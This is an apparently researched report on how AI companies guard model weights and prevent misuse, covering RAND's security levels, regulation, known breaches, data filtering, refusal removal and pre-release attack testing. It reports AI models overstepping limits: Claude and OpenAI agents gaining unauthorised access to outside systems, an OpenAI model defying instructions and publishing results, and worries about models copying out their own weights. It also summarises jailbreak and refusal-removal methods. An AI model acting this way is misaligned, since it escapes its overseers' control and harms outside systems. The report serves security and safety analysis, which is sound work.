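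Both companies also accepted delays. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, Anthropic stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks to improve its monitoring and isolation. Anthropic had previously argued that there was no immediate need to pause if it followed its safety rules, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an account of an OpenAI statement by the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after one got around its network restrictions on 20 September. Rivalry evidently doesn't prevent all delay, at least after a serious incident.

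The timing fits Gordon and Loeb's model better than a simple link between revenue and security. Spending rose when the companies saw a greater threat. Anthropic's increase began before its July incidents, while OpenAI's largest known effort came after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the attack and early evidence of the company's next model's abilities had "added urgency" to its work on safeguards.

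External cost may also help explain a gap in Anthropic's spring effort. The company strengthened the systems that held its own weights and its customers' data, but later said it had missed evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. The July incidents happened in such evaluations and affected outsiders' computers. But a simple oversight would have left the same gap, so this is weak evidence about the company's motives.

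Neither Anthropic's August post nor OpenAI's reply to Reuters gives a total security budget. OpenAI has announced rewards of up to $172,000 for people who report exceptional flaws, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026), but the size of one reward is weak evidence of overall spending. If an engineer costs $1 million a year, which is only a guess, 150 engineers would cost about $38 million for three months. The delayed features would add to that. Without the companies' budgets and estimates of their own losses, outsiders cannot tell whether either company spends as much on security as its own interest would justify.

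### Laws that make weak security more expensive

A law can give a company a reason to prevent damage that it would otherwise leave other people to bear. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, though a few governments had begun to make some practices legally required. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but a company that writes its own framework can usually change it.

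The European Union's AI Act imposes the broadest duty. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. A year later the European Commission gained the power to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The voluntary code that developers can use to show compliance treats open and closed models differently where the danger differs. It exempts a model from the security measures if anyone can already download a more capable one. The measures also stop applying once the developer publishes the model's weights.

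California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how they protect unreleased weights against theft and tampering by outsiders or their own staff. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is small compared with the sums in the illustration, but publishing the framework makes it easier to catch a company that breaks its promises.

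The federal government has relied more on cooperation. Dey reported for Reuters that the Trump administration had settled the details of voluntary cybersecurity tests by the end of August 2026. Federal trade secret law offers a different incentive, because it protects a company's information only if the company has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. European data protection law also requires AI companies to secure personal information, but that duty doesn't cover a model's weights.

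Suppose the company in the illustration has an annual turnover of $20 billion and must pay a fine of 3% of turnover, or $600 million, after every breach. Its own loss from a breach would rise from $500 million to $1.1 billion. It would increase its security spending from $22 million to $37 million, leaving a 4.3% chance of a breach. The fine would have to be $4.5 billion to make the company spend the full $90 million.

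A smaller fine can work if a careful company does not have to pay it. If a regulator fined the company after a breach only when it had spent less than $90 million on security, a fine of just over $1 billion would be enough, because spending $90 million would remove the risk of a fine. The regulator would need to know what protection is adequate and whether the company had it. It would face some of the same difficulty as a buyer, but it could demand documents and send inspectors.

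## How well AI companies guard their closed models

Judging how well a company guards its weights requires knowing which attackers it is trying to stop. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, sorts attackers into five classes and describes the protection a company would need against each. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people, including government specialists and security staff at leading AI companies.

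RAND focused on weights because they contain the result of everything that goes into training. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, but RAND estimated that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent for about 750 words.

### From amateurs to leading states

RAND calls its classes of attacker OC1 to OC5, where OC stands for operational capacity. OC1 covers hobbyists and people who attack at random. AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, written to accompany a scenario about rapid AI progress, assumes they have up to $1,000 and several days. OC2 covers a professional hacker with up to $10,000 and several weeks, or a stronger group that is not trying very hard.

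OC3 includes major criminal groups, industrial spies and a company's disgruntled employees. RAND put criminal groups and insiders together because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. OC4 covers the standard operations of leading states, which can run more than 100 a year. OC5 covers the handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities.

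Estimates of what an attack would cost can make states look weaker than they are. A tool for breaking into a web browser might cost $500,000 to develop, but an intelligence agency may already have built one for another target and can reuse it at very little cost.

### How someone might reach the weights

RAND listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, in nine groups. An attacker might exploit a software flaw, steal an employee's password, or find a forgotten, badly protected copy. They might also go through a supplier, tap a network, or physically enter a data centre. They might bribe or blackmail an employee, or get an accomplice hired. A few of the methods are specific to AI, such as sabotaging the software that developers use to train models.

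Most of these attacks have worked against real organisations. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer. The program's maker had released a patch more than two years earlier.

The experts scored each route from 1 to 5 by how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company with basic protection. Eight routes scored 1 for the three weaker classes of attacker but higher for states, so a company that plans only for criminals may leave those routes open. Money spent defending one route does not make up for neglecting another, because a company with secure software can still lose its weights through a bribed technician.

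RAND's list does not include a model that acts on its own. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, got onto the internet and posted them publicly. The model did not post its weights, but researchers at leading companies worry that a more capable model could copy its own weights to an outside server, or that a malicious employee could use one to do so.

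### Five levels of security

Each of RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, should stop the matching class of attacker. Each level also includes all the controls from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Typical controls |
|---|---|---|
| **SL1** | Amateurs | Login with more than a password; access only for staff who need it; a reputable cloud provider |
| **SL2** | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; guarded data centres; logs of all sensitive actions; outside security reviews |
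| **SL3** | Criminal groups and insiders | Very few stores of weights; software that lets staff use weights without copying them; approval by several people; two independent layers of defence |
| **SL4** | Standard operations by leading states | Isolated storage; hardware that limits how fast data can leave; vetting of investors; four independent layers |
| **SL5** | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters; eight independent layers |

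RAND offered these controls as a starting point for security teams, not a standard that a company could pass or fail. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 controls would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. They also disagreed about how many employees could safely have access to the weights. Some wanted a number in the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

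Higher security levels are less convenient as well as more expensive. At SL4, preventing leaks comes before the company's other goals. At SL5, if a fault in the isolated network stops the service, engineers are not allowed to plug in an outside device to find the problem, even while customers wait.

### Why money cannot buy the top level quickly

RAND wrote in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". It did not think a company could use the products then on sale to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. One missing product was a device that would hold the weights and run the model without ever releasing the file, much as a tamper-resistant chip uses a cryptographic key without revealing it. Even a rich company cannot buy such a device until engineers have designed it, tested it and manufactured it in quantity.

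Other parts of SL5 also take time. Companies may have to change how they build data centres, find extremely reliable suppliers for hardware and software, and hire people who have dealt with foreign intelligence agencies. RAND thought some of this could take years and would probably need help from the national security community. A developer that waits until its model is dangerous enough to attract a leading state will therefore start too late.

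In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the first author of the RAND study, proposed a national effort to reach the top level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by another group, begins to turn RAND's outline into detailed requirements for AI data centres. It defines the level as security that "could plausibly thwart" such attacks, so even full success would leave some risk.

### Why a popular service is harder to guard

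A developer can isolate a model that nobody is using, but customers expect a commercial model to answer at any hour. RAND recognised that this limits how far a company can isolate such a model, and even RAND's SL5 benchmark makes an exception to complete isolation for weights in production use.

Encryption protects stored weights, but a processor ordinarily has to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by decrypting the weights only inside a protected area of the hardware that even the machine's operator cannot read. The experts overwhelmingly favoured it as the next step, though RAND judged in mid-2024 that it was not yet ready for production.

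Companies can also limit how much data leaves their servers, since a large model may take up a terabyte. Suppose a service sends each of its million users 20 kilobytes of text a day, or 20 gigabytes in total. A thief who could hide stolen data in 1% of that traffic would need 5,000 days, or almost 14 years, to get a terabyte out. With 100 million users, the thief would need only 50 days.

These numbers are made up, and a company can set stricter limits on individual machines. But a limit on a service's total output has to rise with the number of users, which weakens it. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive.

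### What the companies have promised

The main developers' published policies differ in how precisely they specify which attackers they aim to stop. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a standard meant to prevent criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees from stealing the weights. It did not aim to stop the most capable states or employees who already had access to systems that process weights. RAND's SL3 covers disgruntled employees without that exception, so Anthropic's target was somewhat lower.

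Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework used RAND's security levels. It recommended SL2 for a model that could give serious help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for one that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for one that could automate that research. Google presented these as recommendations for the whole industry, because one company's security does less good if thieves can steal an equally capable model from a competitor.

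OpenAI's April 2025 framework required strong security for models with "High" capabilities. It listed measures such as access controls and independent audits but did not tie them to RAND's classes of attacker. In August 2025 xAI aimed to protect its most important model information from a motivated attacker outside government. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft only as far as this was technically feasible and commercially practicable.

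None of these policies promised SL5. Companies often revise them, so a pledge from 2025 is not a reliable guide to what a company does later. The voluntary European code sets a more stable minimum. Its signatories agree to guard against insiders and non-state attackers, which is close to SL3.

Outsiders can compare companies' security promises more easily than their actual protection. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, graded the main companies in 2025, but it relied largely on published documents and a questionnaire rather than testing their defences. A specialist said in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, that the companies' actual security levels are not public and that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops. She expected this practice to decline and did not accuse any particular company, but any developer that allowed it would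 fall short of RAND's benchmark for SL2.

### The known breaches

The table lists six publicly known cases at three of the richest AI companies. None is known to have involved the theft of weights.

| When | What got out | How | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2023** | Details about OpenAI's GPT-4 | An outsider got into internal message channels | OpenAI confirmed the intrusion but said it reached only channels open to all staff |
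| **2022–2023** | Thousands of pages about Google's AI technology | An engineer copied confidential files | A federal jury convicted him in January 2026 |
| **March 2026** | Source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool | Anthropic included it in a public release by mistake | Anthropic, which blamed human error |
| **July 2026** | Access to OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and the company's main code repository | Outside researchers exploited flaws in a developer forum | The security firm Hacktron AI; OpenAI thanked the researchers |
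| **October 2026** | Business contacts and basic account records at Anthropic; possibly salaries, meeting transcripts and messages | A security start-up exploited flaws in other companies' software | Anthropic confirmed the records; the start-up, Cathedral, claims the rest |
| **October 2026** | Possibly conversations in an OpenAI executive conference room | An engineer allegedly hid a recording device | US prosecutors; no court had ruled on the charge by November |

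The Google case is the only one a court has decided. The jury found that the engineer stole the information to benefit China. The files were mainly about the chips and computer systems Google uses to train its models.

The recording device is one of several allegations against the OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national. Prosecutors also say he used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers, according to the Reuters report in The Indian Express. He was allegedly in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture. His lawyers did not respond to Reuters. OpenAI said its recent actions showed that its security programme was identifying and responding to risks.

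### Two intrusions by outside researchers

Three people from Hacktron got into OpenAI's systems in less than 72 hours, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026). They spent under $3,000 on AI services, and OpenAI paid them a reward of $6,500. Not counting their own time, their spending fits RAND's budget for an OC2 attack. SL2 security should stop most such attacks but not all, so one success does not show that OpenAI falls below it. The attack does suggest that AI lets a small team do more with the same money, so the budgets in RAND's classes may now understate the threat.

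The researchers reached a repository that held most of OpenAI's code. Employees had worried that anyone who could read the code would see details of projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity used to give some protection, but AI agents can now search it quickly. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main one contains no weights. It also said it had taken steps to make similar attacks less likely.

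Cathedral, which former members of the US government's cost-cutting office DOGE had founded a few months earlier, tested Anthropic's security under a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. Its researchers spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. They then set AI agents to work on other suppliers' business software, and in less than 12 hours the agents found ways into Anthropic's internal systems. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral accessed meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and messages on the workplace chat service Slack.

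Anthropic confirmed that someone had accessed a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said that nobody had reached its source code, its weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Big Bang News' *Hackeo a Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not confirm the kinds of information Cathedral listed, so the claim about salaries and transcripts rests on Cathedral's own report.

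Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security danger and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had looked at as little data as possible. Inc. Russia reported that Anthropic disconnected the affected services until their suppliers had confirmed repairs, and that there was no sign anyone else had used the flaws.

Both sides had reasons to shape the story. Cathedral sells cybersecurity to the US government, and an alarming report helps it find customers, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, a security executive at the AI company Cognition who reviewed the findings for *The Washington Post*, thought they were serious and that Anthropic could have handled its outside software much better. Cathedral failed against Anthropic's own software, which is modest evidence in Anthropic's favour.

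Infobae concluded that AI companies guard their models closely but run the rest of their business on ordinary office software, and that the attackers got into the office systems but were kept out of the models. The distinction is useful, but there is no public evidence that Hacktron or Cathedral tried to reach the weights, so their intrusions hardly tested the defenses around them. Access to office systems can also help someone steal the weights. A foreign agency could use salary records and meeting transcripts to work out which employees have access to the weights and which of them might accept a bribe.

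Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. A same-day response may be too late to protect a message, which an intruder can read in seconds, but it would be more useful against someone trying to copy a terabyte of weights through a restricted connection.

### What a list of breaches cannot show

Six cases in about four years can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many attacks failed and how many succeeded unnoticed. The list also over-represents companies that invite outsiders to look for flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI both pay for such reports, which is good practice but also produces embarrassing headlines. A company that discourages testing may have fewer known cases even if its security is worse.

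We also lack records that would let us compare closed developers with those that publish weights, so we can't tell whether closed developers are less secure. Open developers have had breaches too, including Hugging Face in July 2026. In 2022 the criminal group Lapsus$ stole employee passwords and confidential information from NVIDIA, which publishes weights for some of its models. The group claimed to have taken about a terabyte, roughly the size of a large model, so a model's size alone is not much protection against theft.

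The record contradicts a strong version of the investment argument, the claim that a closed company's wealth keeps its secrets safe. Small teams got into OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal systems despite the companies' large revenues. But these breaches are weak evidence about the security of the weights, which a company may reasonably guard far more heavily than its sales software.

### Research secrets are harder to contain

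Nearly everything in the table is business information, code or research knowledge. Weights are large and can stay in a few data centres, whereas a researcher can remember an idea for training a better model and explain it to someone else. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 routes by which an attacker could obtain this kind of research knowledge, and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen may be enough.

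More people need to understand a model's design than need a copy of its weights. Engineers who make a model faster, for example, have to know how it is designed, but most of them don't need the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of the openness of university research, partly to attract staff and partly because discussion leads to new ideas. In 2023, OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner titled a memo about the danger of Chinese infiltration "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". Restricting what researchers can see might have reduced that danger, but it could also have slowed their work.

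A thief with enough hardware can use stolen weights at once, but the model will gradually become outdated. Using a stolen training method still requires data, engineers and a great deal of computing power, but the thief can apply it to several later models. A well-funded government might therefore prefer the method, while a criminal who wants immediate help with attacks would want the weights.

A developer that publishes its weights can still keep its training methods secret, and those methods can be stolen just as a closed developer's can. The theft of research secrets is therefore mostly a problem for all advanced developers rather than an argument for or against open release. For closed models, such a theft is mainly indirect evidence of how carefully the company controls access in general.

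### The leak of Meta's LLaMA

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a file-sharing link to the weights on a public forum. Meta tried to have copies removed but could not get the weights back, and people soon adapted the models to run on ordinary laptops.

This leak was different from a theft out of a guarded data centre. Meta had deliberately sent copies to many people outside the company, so its control depended on every recipient keeping their promise not to share them. One breach was enough to make the models openly available, without Meta's consent and without a final decision that they were safe to publish. Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for general download that July.

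RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. The second involved the French developer Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed in January 2024 that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked an older model. Limited release may still suit a model that would do little harm if it leaked. But if the model is dangerous, recipients can still leak the weights, while other defenders have no access with which to prepare.

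### Have closed weights been stolen?

Thieves have taken weights from at least one closed developer. In October 2022 NovelAI, a small company that sold access to an image generator, confirmed a break-in. The files that then circulated online included the generator's weights. The International AI Safety Report, which covers general-purpose AI, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. The known incidents of 2026 do not change that finding. The people who used Claude Mythos Preview without permission had access to a running model, not its weights. Anthropic said that Cathedral had not reached its weights, and OpenAI said that the main code repository, which Hacktron entered, contains no weights.

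Those statements come from the companies themselves, which can only report thefts they have noticed. Theft can be hard to notice because copying a file leaves the original in place. RAND found that most sophisticated long-term intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

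A company that notices a theft may also keep quiet. OpenAI told its staff about the 2023 intrusion, but the public learned of it from *The New York Times* more than a year later. California's law on frontier models requires companies to report the theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury. A legal researcher quoted in Transformer thought that even the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would not have been reportable under the California, New York or Illinois laws. California's lawmakers had considered making companies' regular risk reports public, but dropped the idea after the industry objected.

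Some companies have a duty to report security breaches. Those that sign the European code agree to tell the EU's AI Office if someone takes a model's weights, but the office does not have to tell the public. Companies with shares on American stock exchanges must disclose breaches that would matter to investors. This rule covers Google and Meta, but OpenAI and Anthropic were still planning to list their shares in November 2026.

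The more likely a theft is to become public, the more reassuring it is to hear of none. Suppose we start with a 10% estimate that someone stole a leading model's weights during the past year. If such a theft had a 90% chance of becoming public by now, hearing of none should lower the estimate to about 1%. If the chance was only 20%, the estimate should fall only to about 8%.

Activists or criminals who stole a model might publish the file, demand a ransom or offer it for sale, which would tend to reveal the theft. The LLaMA and NovelAI leaks became known because copies of the weights spread online. An intelligence agency would have good reason to use a stolen model quietly. The lack of a known theft is therefore fairly good evidence that nobody has taken a leading closed model in order to publish it, but poor evidence that no government has a copy.

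## Safeguards against misuse on closed and published models

A developer that protects its weights from theft still has to stop customers from misusing the model. It can use several layers of safeguards, so that if one misses a harmful request, the next may block it.

| Layer | What it does | After publication of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Choice of training data** | Keeps the model from learning dangerous material | Remains until someone teaches the model that material |
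| **Trained refusals** | Make the model decline harmful requests | Remain until someone trains them away |
| **Filters** | Check each request and answer, often with a smaller AI model called a classifier | Work only if whoever runs the model adds them |
| **Monitoring** | Looks for suspicious patterns across many conversations | Possible on commercial hosts, but not on private machines |
| **Account bans** | Cut off a user | Same as monitoring |
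| **Central updates** | Correct the model and filters for everyone at once | Reach only users who choose to install them |

Different safeguards catch different kinds of misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian user who asked Claude for help with malware and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests, but the safeguards did worse when the user split the work into small, harmless-looking tasks. A filter that checks one request at a time can easily miss such a project, whereas someone who looks at the account's whole history may recognise it.

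### What monitoring found at Anthropic

The same publication describes five cases of scientists using Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders can't easily check its account.

In May 2026 a filter on Claude blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to find mutations that would help the chikungunya virus spread and evade the immune system, and planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude. The platform sent its traffic through American servers and used a service that does not store conversations. Anthropic banned the accounts, helped take down the relay networks, and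 alerted governments and other AI companies. The investigation began with a single blocked request, which Anthropic could not have seen if the scientists had been running a model on their own machines.

But the operator regained access within days. It also reprogrammed the platform to send biology questions to models with weaker safeguards. Claude wrote much of the code for this, because the operator had described the task as reducing excessive refusals.

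In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning work on adapting bird flu to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked such work, so the researcher used two of its weakest models, which the company judged gave mostly clerical help. The safeguards blocked less in the other three cases. A customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a whole grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filter allowed this because the application was about weakening a virus. It also allowed most of the work in two projects on venoms and toxins, because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices from making known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new compounds.

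Anthropic concluded that a filter cannot reliably detect a scientist's intent, and that developers should offer the most advanced biological abilities only to vetted users. It also wanted providers to keep some record of conversations, which conflicts with the privacy that many business customers want.

Anthropic publicised these cases two months after the dispute over open weights and had a commercial reason to do so, but it also reported failures it could have left out. The cases suggest that monitoring is better at discovering and disrupting misuse than at preventing it. Anthropic separately studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 and used the findings to improve its classifiers, but the number of bans does not show how many offenders it missed.

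A ban also cannot undo work a user has already finished. Someone in Mali, probably a consultant to the state intelligence service, used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The system ran on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic closed the account.

### Removing refusals from published weights

Training a model to refuse changes how it responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so fine-tuning can undo the refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning can consistently defeat existing protections within several hundred steps, each a small adjustment to the model based on a batch of examples. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid one of the best protections tested in the paper, so a user could remove it by accident.

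Most people who want a model without refusals can download one. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, found more than 8,000 results on Hugging Face for "abliterated", a common term for models with their refusals removed. Many of these are presumably versions of the same few models, and the number doesn't show how people use them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, report hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss, the open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025.

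Some researchers have tried to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model, a technique called unlearning. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), current methods fail after a few steps of hostile fine-tuning. These methods seem to suppress the knowledge more than they remove it.

Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless". This is close to true of safeguards that train a model to refuse requests, but too strong for those that keep it from learning dangerous knowledge in the first place.

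### Leaving dangerous material out of training

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether keeping harmful knowledge out of a model is a longer-lasting safeguard than training the model to refuse harmful requests. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words, using unfiltered data for some and filtered data for others.

Their filter first searched each document for a list of terms related to biological threats. More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. A small AI classifier could then examine the rest and let harmless biology through. This took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set.

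The researchers tested the models with questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. A model could do well on the original multiple-choice test without knowing the biology, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder format in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder format. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on subjects other than biology.

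The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed, using 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models whose protections had been added after training. The attack took about 17 hours on two powerful chips, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per chip per hour to rent, so an attacker could easily afford to continue for longer.

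The text for fine-tuning would be harder to get. The fine-tuning documents came from a research project that reportedly spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and truly dangerous material might take more money and expertise to collect. Filtering may therefore stop a novice but not a government laboratory that already has the data.

Filtering also did not stop the models from using information supplied with a question. They did well when given a passage containing the answer, so a model that can search the web might make up for much of what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could read the passage directly, which limits how much the model adds. Circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects, made the models worse at using such passages. But no combination of protections withstood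 an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passages.

These were small models that the researchers had not trained to hold conversations, and the tests measured knowledge, not the ability to carry out laboratory work. Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. In other experiments, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into producing it. Cybersecurity knowledge may also be hard to filter out, because a model can learn much of what it needs to attack software from ordinary programming material, which a developer would not want to remove.

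Several leading developers say they filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked the result. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a published model has this protection or only a weak version of it.

### Attacking gpt-oss before its release

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as a capable attacker could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the attacker had technical skill, good data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but could not train such a model from scratch.

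Researchers first rewarded a model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while largely preserving its other abilities. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and to find errors that another model had inserted into laboratory instructions. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 competition-style hacking puzzles.

The biology training helped considerably, partly because the model stopped refusing requests. But the altered model still scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on every internal biology test except one, which it led by one point. It was also still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model already available. The cybersecurity training made little difference. Without hints,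 none of the models completed any of the simulated network attacks.

OpenAI's internal rules classed a model as "High" risk in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI released gpt-oss after its safety advisers concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" in either biology or cybersecurity.

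This is a much better test than asking a finished model dangerous questions and counting its refusals, because it measures what the model can do for an attacker who has removed those refusals. But it only gives a minimum for what attackers might achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and they did not retrain the model on the dangerous documents OpenAI had removed. Attackers can also keep improving their methods for years after a release.

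The experiment also tested a mild form of data filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved the material from several biology datasets, but gpt-oss still did as well in biology as expected from its general ability. A model may need to see a fact only a few times to learn it, so removing some copies is a much weaker measure than removing them all.

OpenAI gave considerable weight to the fact that other open-weight models were already nearly as capable as gpt-oss. The comparison was cautious in that it probably overstated gpt-oss's lead, because the researchers did not give rival models the same hostile training. But Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, could together add a great deal of risk. They recommended that developers also consider a model's absolute danger.

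Özcan and colleagues objected that OpenAI made its decision without external oversight. SecureBio ran some of the tests and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gave feedback, but OpenAI decided what level of risk was acceptable. Özcan and colleagues also noted that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. Worst-case testing takes skilled staff and a lot of computing power, so investment matters to the safety of published models as well as closed ones.

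### Training dangerous knowledge into removable parts

Filtering removes certain knowledge from a model for every user, including a vaccine laboratory that needs it. Anthropic has called filtering "a blunt instrument" for this reason. A developer could train a separate model for each group of users, but training even one leading model is extremely expensive.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method that the research company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. The method adds a small group of artificial neurons to the model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, for example, it uses both its general neurons and the virology neurons, but most of the learning goes into the virology neurons. The developer can later delete those neurons to remove most of the model's knowledge of virology.

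The researchers first tried the method on children's stories, where they could switch off topics such as aliens. They then trained a model with 800 million weights on general text and four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised computer code. Deleting a part of the model worked nearly as well as never training it on the subject, and the knowledge was about as hard to restore through hostile fine-tuning. For comparison, they also tested an unlearning method, but the knowledge it removed came back almost completely.

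One training run with four removable parts can produce 16 versions of a model. The method also worked better than filtering when the researchers removed the subject labels from half of the training data, which matters in practice because no developer can label billions of documents perfectly.

A developer could use this method to publish a version without the dangerous parts and offer the full model to vetted users. Dario Amodei mentioned the research in Anthropic's July statement as a possible way to make open-weight models safer, but Anthropic had not used the method in its products. The largest model in the experiments had 5 billion weights, far fewer than leading models. Roland and colleagues had not yet worked out how to turn a model built with this method into an assistant that follows instructions. They measured how well the models predicted text but did not test whether the models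 could help with an attack.

The method was more effective in larger models by one measure, because deleting a part lowered their performance further below that of a model trained on everything. But the larger models still contained more knowledge of the deleted subject than the smaller ones. Like filtering, the method would presumably be weaker when a user supplies the missing information.

### What outsiders have found in published weights

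According to the transparency argument, outsiders will find flaws if they can inspect a model. Researchers inspect weights by running experiments that an ordinary chat service does not allow. They can measure what happens inside the model, alter it, and attack it as often as they like.

In 2023 researchers in the United States used open-weight models to compute strings of text that made the models answer harmful questions. The same strings often worked on closed models, with success rates of up to 88% on GPT-3.5 and 54% on GPT-4, but only 2% on Claude 2. The researchers needed weights to compute the strings, but anyone could then paste them into a chat window. In 2024 another group studied 13 open chat models and found that refusal depended on a simple internal feature in all of them. This helped explain why refusals are fragile, but it made them easier to remove.

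Both discoveries helped attackers and defenders. The 2023 researchers warned the companies before publishing, and testers now routinely use similar attacks, as O'Brien and colleagues did on their filtered models. The evidence that open research has made closed products safer is less direct. Roland and colleagues worked with Anthropic, compared their method with data filtering and thanked O'Brien for comments, so ideas clearly pass between open and closed research. But their method was still experimental, and closed developers rarely say which outside findings led to their safeguards.

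Some of the most useful work required more than published weights. To learn what filtering does, O'Brien and colleagues had to control the training data and train new models. They could not have run this experiment on a model released only as finished weights. They published their code and models so that others could continue the work, but as a precaution withheld the documents they had filtered out.

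Outsiders can find many other flaws through conversation alone. In September 2026 the security company Mindgard persuaded Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, that it was in a safe testing environment. According to CBS News, the model then gave instructions for making bombs and chemical weapons, and wrote instructions for a second, even less restricted assistant. The exercise took a week. Mindgard reported the flaw to Moonshot but had received no reply when CBS published its story.

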